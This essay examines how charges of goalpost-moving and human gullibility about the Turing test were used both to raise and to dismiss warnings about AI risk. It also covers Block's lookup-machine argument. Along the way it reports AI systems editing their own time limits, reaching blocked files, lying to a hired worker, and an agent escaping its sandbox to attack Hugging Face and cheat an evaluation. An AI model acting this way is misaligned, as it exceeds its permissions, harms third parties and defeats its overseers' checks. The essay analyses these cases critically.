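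The argument depends on the comparison with the reactor, which the test results don't support. Physicists in 1942 had a theory that connected reactors to bombs. Both rely on a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others, so the reactor demonstrated something a bomb needed. No comparable theory connects a machine that can pass for a student with one that can outwit everybody. The connection looks even weaker because GPT-4.5 needed a persona prompt to win, and its interrogators paid more attention to slang and typos than to reasoning. Tegmark also used AGI to mean a system smarter than people at virtually all tasks, not one at about human level, and a chat can reveal even less about whether such a system is near.

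He had a better argument in the same talk. Only six years earlier, he said, most AI experts had thought machines were decades away from mastering language and knowledge as ChatGPT had. If they were so wrong, nobody should be confident that AGI is a long way off. This argument doesn't depend on a chatbot resembling a reactor. It also supports a more modest conclusion, since a bad forecast about language makes other forecasts less certain but doesn't show that AGI is near.

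### Waiting for a fire alarm

Tegmark used Fermi's reactor as an example of a sign that experts could read, but an earlier well-known warning about AI had used it as an example of one that hardly anybody saw. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, recalls that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later Fermi was running one in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons only from the headlines about Hiroshima. Similarly, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

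He argued against waiting for a clear signal before starting work on AI safety, and illustrated the problem with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five out of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student was trying to look calm and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

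A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI, because people can always argue about what a particular advance means.

He also doubted that the experts who called AGI distant were basing their forecasts on any real model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that it was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other said that scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence, would not rise from 50%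 or 60% to 80% or 90%. Within months a new method had reached about 70%. This did not prove the forecast wrong, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, but it brought scores closer to 80%.

In September 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander accused people of moving the goalposts and turned the accusation into a warning in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. His examples include the Turing test, chess, Winograd schemas, art and new mathematical proofs. When he studied philosophy around 2004, a popular view was that a computer was probably conscious if it claimed to be, without having been deliberately programmed to do so. Language models now readily make that claim, and people laugh it off as imitation.

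Alexander said that people in 2010 could easily describe a dangerous AI. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its makers had never programmed and didn't want, and edit its own code or break out of its testing environment. He thought AI had now done all of these things and that nobody was frightened.

His evidence for lying is the weakest. He counts false statements by chatbots as lies, on the grounds that researchers can find signs inside a model that it "knows" better, but many such statements may be plain mistakes. For unwanted behaviour he cites the Bing chatbot that declared its love for Roose. The other two cases concern AI systems tampering with the computers they ran on:

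- Sakana, a Japanese company, built an "AI scientist" that wrote computer science papers. When the system could not finish a paper within its time limit, it edited its own code to remove the limit.
- OpenAI asked its o1 model, nicknamed Strawberry, to break into a protected file as a test of its hacking skills. The testers had set up the computer wrongly and the file was out of reach. The model got at it through a part of the system that should have been closed to it.

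Both have ordinary explanations. Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the Sakana case, pointed out that the system's coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, so a time-out naturally led the model to remove the time limit. OpenAI had asked o1 to hack something and called the result benign, but added that gathering extra resources to reach a goal is a key element of power-seeking. Alexander accepts these explanations. He worries about a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape and copy themselves, and people treat it as one more job for the cybersecurity department.

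He names hardly anyone who set a standard and then dropped it. That would be a serious fault if he were accusing particular critics of bad faith, but it matters less for a forecast of how the public will react. Although the best-known critics mostly kept their standards, public expectations did shift, which is enough to support the first step of his argument.

The argument is harder to apply to danger than to intelligence. People lose nothing by deciding that a chess program isn't intelligent after all. But a company whose system has broken into someone else's computer faces angry victims and perhaps a court, so it has reasons to act whatever anyone thinks of machine intelligence. Alexander's worry still makes sense in a narrower form, which is that engineers may repair every fault without anyone asking what the faults have in common.

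### When a shrug is the right response

Yudkowsky himself states a strong objection to this use of the goalpost charge. People don't know in advance how hard a task will be for a machine. If experts believe that twenty tasks all need general intelligence, but three of them have shortcuts, machines will probably manage those three first. The early successes will then be mostly tasks whose difficulty the experts overrated. He calls this adverse selection. His example is Deep Blue's victory, from which he thinks people learned more about chess than about progress in AI.

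By this reasoning, someone who is unimpressed by a newly passed milestone will often be right. A five-minute conversation with an untrained judge may be another task that has a shortcut. People who dismiss signs of danger will often be right too, since a system that removes its own time limit sounds far more alarming to someone who doesn't know how its coding tool works. Alexander concedes that he can't call these reactions wrong, and that it would have been a mistake to announce after ELIZA's first "patient" that researchers had solved intelligence.

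Adverse selection doesn't justify dismissing every success, however. Yudkowsky considered how a machine had succeeded, and AlphaGo impressed him more than Deep Blue because it seemed to apply fairly general learning techniques to one game. By that measure, GPT-4.5's pass is closer to AlphaGo's victory than to Goostman's. Goostman's makers built a character to fool judges, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 for general use, and Jones and Bergen only had to add instructions. Alexander finds that a single advance tends to look like a trick, but dismissing a long run of advances looks more like moving the goalposts.

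People who warn about AI risk can also choose signs of AGI that turn out to be poor. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI still pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. He also wrote as if an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. A later commenter on his essay said that ChatGPT did seem smart in conversation and asked whether that made it an AGI. Someone who expects AGI soon and replies that conversation was easier than it looked is reasoning just as people did about chess after 1997.

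### Credulity as the danger

The gullibility charge supports a different warning, that people who trust a machine for bad reasons can be harmed as a result, even if the machine understands nothing. A critic who thinks the Turing test measures only gullibility therefore has no reason to be reassured when a machine passes.

Weizenbaum drew this conclusion from people's reactions to ELIZA. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, including psychotherapy, even if computers could do them. He feared that people who so easily credited a simple program with understanding would hand over decisions that call for human judgement and care. He did not fear that ELIZA would grow more capable by itself. More capable programs make the danger he described worse, because users have better reason to trust them with some tasks and may extend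 that trust to others.

In The Atlantic in 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against machines that pass for people. He compared these "counterfeit people" to counterfeit money, which governments have punished severely because it destroys trust (quoted in the philosopher Eric Schliesser's *Counterfeit digital persons*, 2023). AI lets anyone make counterfeit people that pass for real online. People can hardly help treating whatever talks sensibly as a person, and Dennett thought even experts would find this almost impossible to resist. In passages reproduced in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he warned that the counterfeits could talk people into views that leave them open to more manipulation, or that people might stop paying attention to anything and become passive. Since democracy depends on informed citizens, he concluded that governments should outlaw making counterfeit people or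 passing them along. He also wanted manufacturers to build in a warning system modelled on the pattern that protects banknotes from copying.

Of these warnings, Dennett's rests most directly on what a Turing test measures, which is whether people can tell a machine from a person. The results are also relevant to his fear about trust, because interrogators often mistook real people for machines. The interrogators knew they might be talking to a machine, but people who learn to expect machines everywhere may start making the same mistake in ordinary life.

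Schliesser accepts the risk but thinks Dennett exaggerated what would follow from it. He argues that counterfeit money mainly hurt rulers, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes, and that countries abolished the death penalty for counterfeiting without collapsing. Societies already have passwords, identity checks and votes that politicians must cast in person, and they can develop more defences. He also doubts that democracy has ever depended on well-informed voters, because parties, the press and interest groups make up for much of what individuals don't know. He fears that governments will overreact and build a surveillance state to keep counterfeit people out. His argument is a good reply to the claim that civilisation is at stake, but it largely fails to answer the smaller claim that machines passing as people do harm.

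Some readers at Daily Nous thought that Dennett had contradicted his own philosophy. He had long held that something has beliefs if treating it as having them, which he called taking the intentional stance, is a good way to predict what it does. These readers asked what makes a chatbot a fake if the stance works for it. Other commenters replied that Dennett was talking about counterfeit *people*, and had never said that everything with beliefs is a person. He could grant that a chatbot has beliefs and still want to forbid it to pose as a human being, so his warning doesn't depend on whether machines think.

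Marcus also separated intelligence from danger. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in the week of the pause letter, he reported that people were surprised when he amplified Geoffrey Hinton's worries about AI. Hinton had shared the Turing Award with Bengio. Marcus answered that his beliefs hadn't changed and that he still didn't think LLMs had much to do with AGI. He argued that the harm a system can do depends mostly on how much access it has, since one fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. His near-term worry was "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that developers connect to other software. OpenAI had just reported that a model had tricked a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Marcus thought that if a model could do that, criminals could do much more with it.

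Marcus, the test's harshest critic, came to sign a letter that Bengio defended by citing the test because both men were worried about people misusing a convincing machine. Marcus did not sign the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he wasn't much concerned about extinction for the time being because the scenarios weren't concrete enough. His separate argument for preparing anyway rests on uncertainty, not on the gullibility of users. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he says he would bet heavily that progress with LLMs is slowing, but wouldn't bet the species on it. He argues that even a 5% chance that he is wrong would justify acting at once.

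Three years after Dennett's essay, Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, said that Dennett had been right. He concedes that AI systems may still reason badly, but says their makers built them for mimicry, and that the mimicry is now good enough to require a law. He wants the law to ban anyone from presenting machine output as human, which would forbid what a machine has to do in a Turing test, and to stop chatbots from using the first person.

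Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, wanted to replace Turing's test with one of what AI can do in the world, because he thought appearances revealed too little (Suleyman, 2023, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*). Two years later, he was worried about the effect appearances would have on people. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Suleyman (2025) says that machines had passed the Turing test "with little fanfare" and that the next threshold is "seemingly conscious AI", which shows every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious. He expects that developers could build it within two or three years by giving existing models long memories, consistent personalities, apparent desires and the freedom to pursue goals. He warns that many people would believe such an AI was conscious, and that nobody could easily prove them wrong because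 consciousness can't be observed directly in another being. Some would then campaign for AI rights, causing a bitter new dispute in society.

He calls the question of whether AI is really conscious a distraction, because the illusion will have its effects either way. He proposes designing AI that always presents itself as AI and never claims to have feelings. So far, surveys of what people believe about chatbots give his forecast only limited support.

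Suleyman also insists that such a system will arise only if someone engineers it, not by accident. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, disagrees. In IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious*, she says that developers may add natural language, memory and empathy separately because each is useful, and unintentionally end up with something that seems conscious. If she is right, companies can't avoid the problem merely by deciding not to build conscious-seeming machines.

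*CEO of Microsoft AI's seemingly conscious AI post*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection to Suleyman's claim that the truth about consciousness can wait. It objects that he offers no test that could show whether a system is conscious. Part of his case needs such a test, unlike the warnings from Dennett and Marcus, because a machine that poses as a human deceives people whether or not it has a mind. Some of the harms Suleyman lists, such as users losing touch with other people, could also occur either way. But a campaign for AI rights is a mistake only if the machines have no claim to them, and a machine designed never to mention feelings wouldn't mention them even if it had some.

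## How were they used to dismiss warnings about AI risk?

Weizenbaum and Dennett thought credulous users made AI more dangerous. Others have taken the same credulity as a reason not to worry. They argue that people overestimate LLMs because they mistake fluent language for intelligence, and that the fear of losing control of AI is misplaced because it comes from this mistake.

The Turing tests partly support the claim about fluency, since interrogators paid more attention to slang and typos than to reasoning. The rest of the argument needs separate evidence, because people can overrate a system that is still very capable, and a less capable system may still do harm.

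Another way to dismiss the warnings is to accept that machines passed the Turing test and point out that life went on much as before. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has often made this observation, though he doesn't deny that AI could be catastrophic.

### Marcus and SkyNet

Marcus made an early version of the fluency argument in The New Yorker in 2014. He wrote that Goostman's victory showed "not the advent of SkyNet or cyborg culture" but how easily people can fool each other. He quoted the passage again in his 2025 post about GPT-4.5, which he subtitled "Don't panic".

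Marcus was right that Goostman, a program that got through a chat by changing the subject, was no sign that machines were about to take over. But this removes only one reason for alarm, and he didn't claim more. Between the two articles he signed the letter asking for a pause in AI development, so his "Don't panic" applies to a test result, not to AI risk in general.

### LeCun and the house cat

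Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, went much further. In October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. He answered "that's complete B.S.", according to TechSpot's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."* He also said LLMs show that "you can manipulate language and not be smart". Clark (2024), in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, quotes the newspaper's summary of his reasoning, which is that the models only predict the next word but are "so good at this that they fool us", and have memorised so much that they can seem to reason.

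LeCun used this low opinion of LLMs to answer people who worry about control. When a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves, LeCun replied that nobody yet had even a hint of how to design a machine smarter than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* explains that he likes the comparison because a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, all of which he thinks LLMs lack. He still held this view in January 2026, when he warned that the industry's reliance on LLMs was leading to a "dead end", according to NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026).

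The comparison with a cat identifies abilities that LLMs lack, but it is reassuring only if LLMs would need those abilities to do serious harm. They may need them to run the world without human help, but it is much less obvious that they need them to break into a computer.

LeCun also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. In June 2023, before a public debate in Toronto, he told the Canadian outlet The Hub that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, he said, because nobody had built one yet. He expected superhuman machines to have no wish to dominate people, since humans got that drive by evolving as a social species, and even orangutans lack it. If engineers found they couldn't make such machines safe, he said, they wouldn't build them. In the meantime, they would test weaker systems in a "sandbox",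 a sealed-off environment where the systems could be turned off.

In the same interview he called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe". He didn't believe that scaling them up would produce human-level intelligence, but said the result would be unsafe if it did. He expected more controllable systems to replace them within five years. His calm therefore depends on his technical forecast, and if scaling does produce human-level intelligence, his own view of LLM safety supports the people he disagrees with.

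### The Munk Debate

The Toronto event was the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023, on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

Mitchell relied more directly on the gullibility charge. She told The Hub that once systems communicate in human language, it is "really hard not to see them as thinking", because people project intelligence and goals onto them. But she said these systems have "no agency of their own" and no desires.

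Mitchell's best example was the captcha story, which Marcus had used to show what criminals might do with AI. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a captcha and lied to him. Mitchell found that the model couldn't access the web. A human experimenter had typed everything in, asked how the model would solve a captcha, and suggested using a worker from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. Readers had credited the model with much of what the experimenter did.

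Here Mitchell checked what the system had done, which is far better evidence than a general remark about human nature. But the story shows only that GPT-4 had little independence in that experiment. Developers could later connect a similar model to the web and let it act without a person typing for it, even if it still had no desires.

Mitchell, who studies complex systems, also had a reason for optimism unrelated to how people see chatbots. She argued that society's many layers of institutions and technology protect it from sudden shocks. AI might spread disinformation, magnify biases or disrupt economies, but she didn't think any of these could threaten humanity's existence. In her view, the only plausible route to such a threat was a person deliberately misusing AI, and she doubted that even this would get through society's defences.

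*Munk Debate on AI*, a post on LessWrong, reports that during the debate she warned against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". According to the post, LeCun didn't seem to share her view that superhuman AI was too far off to take seriously. He thought engineers would build it and make it safe. Anyone convinced by one of them would have had less reason to accept the other's argument.

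*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) recorded a swing of three percentage points against it and declared Mitchell and LeCun the winners, so roughly 64% still saw AI as an existential threat. The swing shows that Mitchell and LeCun's arguments moved a few more people than the other side's did, but it isn't evidence that either side was right.

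### Present harms and imagined minds

The strongest objections to the March 2023 pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. These included Margaret Mitchell, who coauthored *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Bender, Gebru and others. She said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

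In a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, the group wrote that language like the letter's exaggerates what automated systems can do and "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being" behind machine-made text. By this argument, the warnings can fool people just as the chatbots can. Someone who reads the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" may trust ChatGPT's answers too much, and may blame the machine for harm and forget the company that built it.

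The reply lists three harms that the researchers said were already happening:

- Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build profitable products.
- Synthetic media, meaning text and images made by machines, reinforces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information.
- Power is concentrating in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a major moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology.

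The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the reply suggests. Bengio also worried about concentrated power and disinformation, and the researchers agreed with the letter that people need ways to tell real media from synthetic. Their main objection was that worrying about future systems distracts people from present harms, but the reply gives no evidence that it does. Calling a risk hypothetical also doesn't show that it is unlikely.

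In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly treat predictions of AI doom and AI utopia as two forms of the same hype. Melanie Mitchell had told The Hub that claiming an AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity is "great marketing". The marketing value of such claims is a good reason to check them carefully when they come from a company selling AI, but it doesn't make them false. It also does little to explain why people like Yudkowsky, who want the companies to stop, make them.

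Bender, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell rejected talk of extinction but insisted that AI was already hurting people. Melanie Mitchell held a milder version of this position. LeCun was less worried about present harms too. He granted that people would misuse AI, but thought the defenders would outnumber them and have more money and more powerful AI. He pointed out that social media companies already used AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

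### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fluency argument fails if a system can do serious harm with only some useful skills and access to other computers. Marcus made almost this point in 2023, arguing that the danger depends mostly on how much access a system has. An accident at OpenAI tested this in July 2026.

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an incident from earlier the same month, when OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task on a computer without a person directing each step. An agent using two OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the evaluation.

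Some people dismissed the incident as a marketing stunt, but it alarmed others who already feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Elon Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to an X post about recent AI advances, including the break-in. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence.

The agent got into a real company's systems without anyone mistaking it for a person or believing that it had a mind, so whether people overrate chatbots doesn't matter to this case. It may well have lacked a cat's understanding of the physical world, but it didn't need that to break in. The attack therefore shows that AI systems can be less intelligent than they seem and still pose a danger of loss of control, at least for harm on this scale.

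LeCun had offered the reassurance that developers would keep weaker systems in a sandbox and could turn them off. In this case the sandbox failed, and although OpenAI was still able to shut the models down, as LeCun had said, that did not prevent the attack.

The incident doesn't confirm everything people had warned about. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident didn't prove the existence of an independent intelligence, because the AI had not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself. The models were trying to complete a task people had given them, though in a way OpenAI's researchers hadn't anticipated.

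Jackson is right about what happened, but loss of control doesn't require a machine to invent its own goals. Tegmark told The Hub that he feared a system that relentlessly pursues a goal badly matched to human interests, and such a goal can come from a careless instruction. An agent that attacks a company while working on an evaluation is a small example. It is far less serious than human extinction, and we can't judge from one break-in whether the next step is likely.

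It also doesn't vindicate the people who treated a passed Turing test as a warning sign, since interrogators in a five-minute chat don't judge how well a machine can break into computers.

The reply to the pause letter is persuasive about who is to blame. Calling the agent rogue makes it easy to forget that OpenAI ran the evaluation and that its sandbox failed to hold the agent. A person can accept this and still worry about losing control, because a company can be fully responsible for a system it fails to contain.

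### The test that "went whooshing by"

In an October 2025 interview, published as a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, Altman said that the popular conception of the Turing test "sort of went whooshing by". People had long considered it the most important test of AI. Then a machine passed it, the world "freaked out" for a week or two, and "everything just went on". Altman doesn't say that people who were impressed by chatbots had been fooled.

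OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) repeats the observation that people got some great new products "and not much about the world changed". Suleyman had noticed the same thing that year but followed it with a warning.

The observation becomes a reason to dismiss warnings when people extend it to later milestones, as Altman did with AGI in 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* reports that he thought AGI might arrive within five years and change society "surprisingly little", and that he used the Turing test as an example. On a later podcast, he proposed that everyone agree AGI had already gone by. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as saying that it "didn't change the world that much", though he added that it would in the long term.

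Altman has also accused people of moving the goalposts. In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, he says that ten years earlier "a lot of people" would have taken a system like GPT-4 for AGI, whereas now they call it "a nice little chatbot". Getting used to each advance so quickly can make it seem that people will adapt just as easily to the next one.

But he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. In Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready*, he says that not having seen a "really scary giant risk" so far doesn't mean there will never be one. OpenAI treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". His predictions have also changed. In October 2025 he said that AGI "won't actually be the singularity". In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face incident, he said that "we are now, like, in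 the singularity" and that he expected it to be hugely positive.

The Turing test is a poor guide to the effects of later milestones, because passing it gives a machine no new abilities. People could already use GPT-4.5 when Jones and Bergen reported that it had passed, so there was no reason for daily life to change that week. If a system learned to design a weapon or to do AI research without help, the consequences would depend on what people did with that ability, whether or not anyone was surprised by it.

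Altman seems to accept this distinction. In the a16z interview he said that his own equivalent of the Turing test was AI that can do science, which would be "a real change to the world". So he can't argue that AI will pass his test quietly just because it passed Turing's quietly.

Ordinary life is also a bad measure of the risk of a rare disaster. Most years would be uneventful even if there were a small chance of catastrophe each year. A few calm years after GPT-4 are good evidence against predictions of immediate chaos, but weak evidence about the danger from more capable systems.

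Daily life may also have stayed the same partly because people and businesses have been slow to use the AI that already exists. OpenAI says that the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it is "immense". Slow adoption would be a better reason to expect gradual change than what happened with the Turing test.

### Slow adoption as a reason for calm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed that reason in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society gradually, as earlier general technologies did, because people need time to turn a new method into useful products and then to change how they work.

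In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the process into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as LLMs. Developers then build products with it, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Some people then start using the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves, and eventually people adapt their habits to what the technology makes possible. He stresses the big gap between models and products, because tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

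This argument doesn't depend on people being gullible or LLMs being weak. A much better model would still have to go through the same slow stages. Many readers took an interest in the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two call this "strange" and suggest that anyone persuaded by GPT-5's shortcomings may not have understood the thesis.

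Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI can cause harm. In a post on *AI as Normal Technology*, Stephens quotes the essay's outline, which covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues something other than what people intended). They argue that treating AI as a normal technology leads to different ways of reducing these risks. Their main approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm.

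A critic writing as oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual change at first doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A technology could spread slowly for years and still end up doing something no earlier one did. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers what a technology will eventually do from how quickly it spreads at first. The critic still thinks the policy advice in the essay under criticism may be right, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down work on defences.

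Slow adoption protects people best from harms that require widespread use, such as the sudden loss of many jobs. It offers less protection when one careless developer or one criminal can cause the harm. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was taking part in an internal evaluation, so the pace of AI adoption in hospitals or banks made no difference. Resilience would have helped, because better isolation at OpenAI or stronger defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack, whatever anyone believed about superintelligence.

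OpenAI draws on the idea of normal technology to recommend "minimal additional regulatory burdens" for systems at about the level of late 2025. It says governments would need closer international coordination if superintelligence arrived at a speed society had never seen. OpenAI sells the current systems, so it benefits from the first recommendation. Recognizing when such a rapid arrival has begun is the harder problem, and a public that has watched several milestones pass quietly may not be looking for it.

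### The accusations and their uses

People have used each accusation both to raise alarm and to calm it. Altman's placement in the table is the least certain, because he offers reassurance about milestones but not about every risk.

| Accusation | Used to support warnings | Used to dismiss warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Goalpost charge | Scott Alexander, 2024: people who shrug off each milestone will shrug off signs of danger too | Sam Altman, in The Decoder and a16z: people soon get used to each advance, and life goes on |
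| Gullibility charge | Daniel Dennett, 2023: people can hardly help trusting machines that pose as human, so governments should ban them | Yann LeCun, in TechSpot: fluent systems aren't smart, and fears that AI will threaten humanity are "complete B.S." |

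## When is it fair to change the standard after a test has been passed?

Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so people test for things that usually go with it, such as skill at conversation or chess. Sometimes a person or a machine passes the test without being intelligent. Once people find this out, they have a good reason to change the standard.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives a chess example that a colleague had told him was true. A man called Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, waits for the reply, plays that reply against the first, and so on. In effect the grandmasters are playing each other. Someone who took Jones for a genius will change their mind on learning his method, without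 changing what they mean by "genius" or asking him to play better chess.

Psychologists discuss this problem in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, for qualities that have no single agreed measure. Researchers predict what the scores should look like if the test works, then check. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory of the quality, or the experiment may be at fault, and researchers need more evidence to find out which.

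If the Turing test measured general intelligence, we would expect more capable systems to score higher and irrelevant details to make little difference. But GPT-4o tied with ELIZA, and a page of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more intelligent. These results count against the test as a measure of general intelligence, but not as a measure of how well a machine can pass for a person, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. *Turing cycles* adds that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one thing. No single test could measure all of intelligence if it is more than one thing.

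### Block's lookup machine

Block wanted to show that even perfect conversation would not prove intelligence. He began by removing the human judges, because he thought they might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style or accept a mindless one. Because people are gullible, he wrote, some unintelligent program "may be able to fool most any human judge".

In place of the judges he considered a definition. A system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. He then described a machine, much like Maudlin's look-up table, that would meet the definition:

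1. Consider every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of strings is enormous but finite.
2. A team of programmers picks out all the strings in which one party's remarks make sense. To keep the character consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string.
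4. The interrogator replies. The machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

This machine would have a sensible answer to everything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it in. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

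Block's conclusion doesn't require an intelligent machine to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for their journals, but whose minds turn out to process information very differently. Denying that they were intelligent, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". He also thinks that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than its makers', just as a child's is. The lookup machine lacks what he calls "richness" of information processing, though he admits that he can't say exactly what this consists of.

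Block anticipated the charge of moving the goalposts. He considered the objection that he had simply given "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about what goes on inside, and he replied with the examples of Jones and the two grandmasters.

### Could such a machine exist?

By one rough estimate that Block quotes, an hour of conversation would need about 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the number doesn't matter because he was attacking a definition, which a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute.

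The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a lookup machine could keep talking in the real universe. He assumed that its table could fill the universe, storing one bit in every cube about 10^-35 metres wide. People speak about 200 words a minute, and each word carries roughly five bits, so every extra second of conversation makes the table about 100,000 times larger. It would run out of room after 37 seconds. A universe ten times older would add less than a second. The machine also has to fetch each reply in time, and signals can't travel faster than light, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds.

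With a storage density closer to what engineers can achieve, a table with a radius of one mile could cover less than six seconds of conversation, or about 19 words. Shieber says in a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a test this short is not a Turing test at all. The median game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* had eight messages, which would exceed 19 words even at three words per message.

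The same arithmetic applies to the models in those games. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A complete table of that size would cover only the first eight or nine words of a conversation, so Llama can't have won 56% of its games by looking up whole conversations.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber accepts Block's argument that a pass can't strictly guarantee intelligence, because a machine that only looks up stored replies could conceivably pass. He therefore adds to the definition of intelligence the condition that a system must reply sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. No physical machine could break this condition and still pass a test of reasonable length, so a pass is very strong evidence that the machine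 meets it. Aaronson makes a related point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), arguing that the important question is how fast a machine's resource needs grow as the conversation gets longer.

Block had already considered and rejected a condition like this. He argued that adopting it concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also called it ad hoc, since another counterexample might force another amendment. Shieber replies that the table seems unintelligent because it has memorised everything, and a limit on storage is a precise way to rule out memorisation. Shieber has the stronger argument about real machines, because his amendment removes the fault that made the table a counterexample, but Block is still right about the original definition.

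*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) builds the same idea into a measure, which divides the logarithm of the number of independent replies a system can give by the number of bits it takes up. For a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each, the score is

log₂ *m* / (*m* × *b*)

A table with 1,024 ten-bit entries scores about 0.001, and one with a million entries scores about 0.000002. A bigger table is more convincing in conversation but scores lower.

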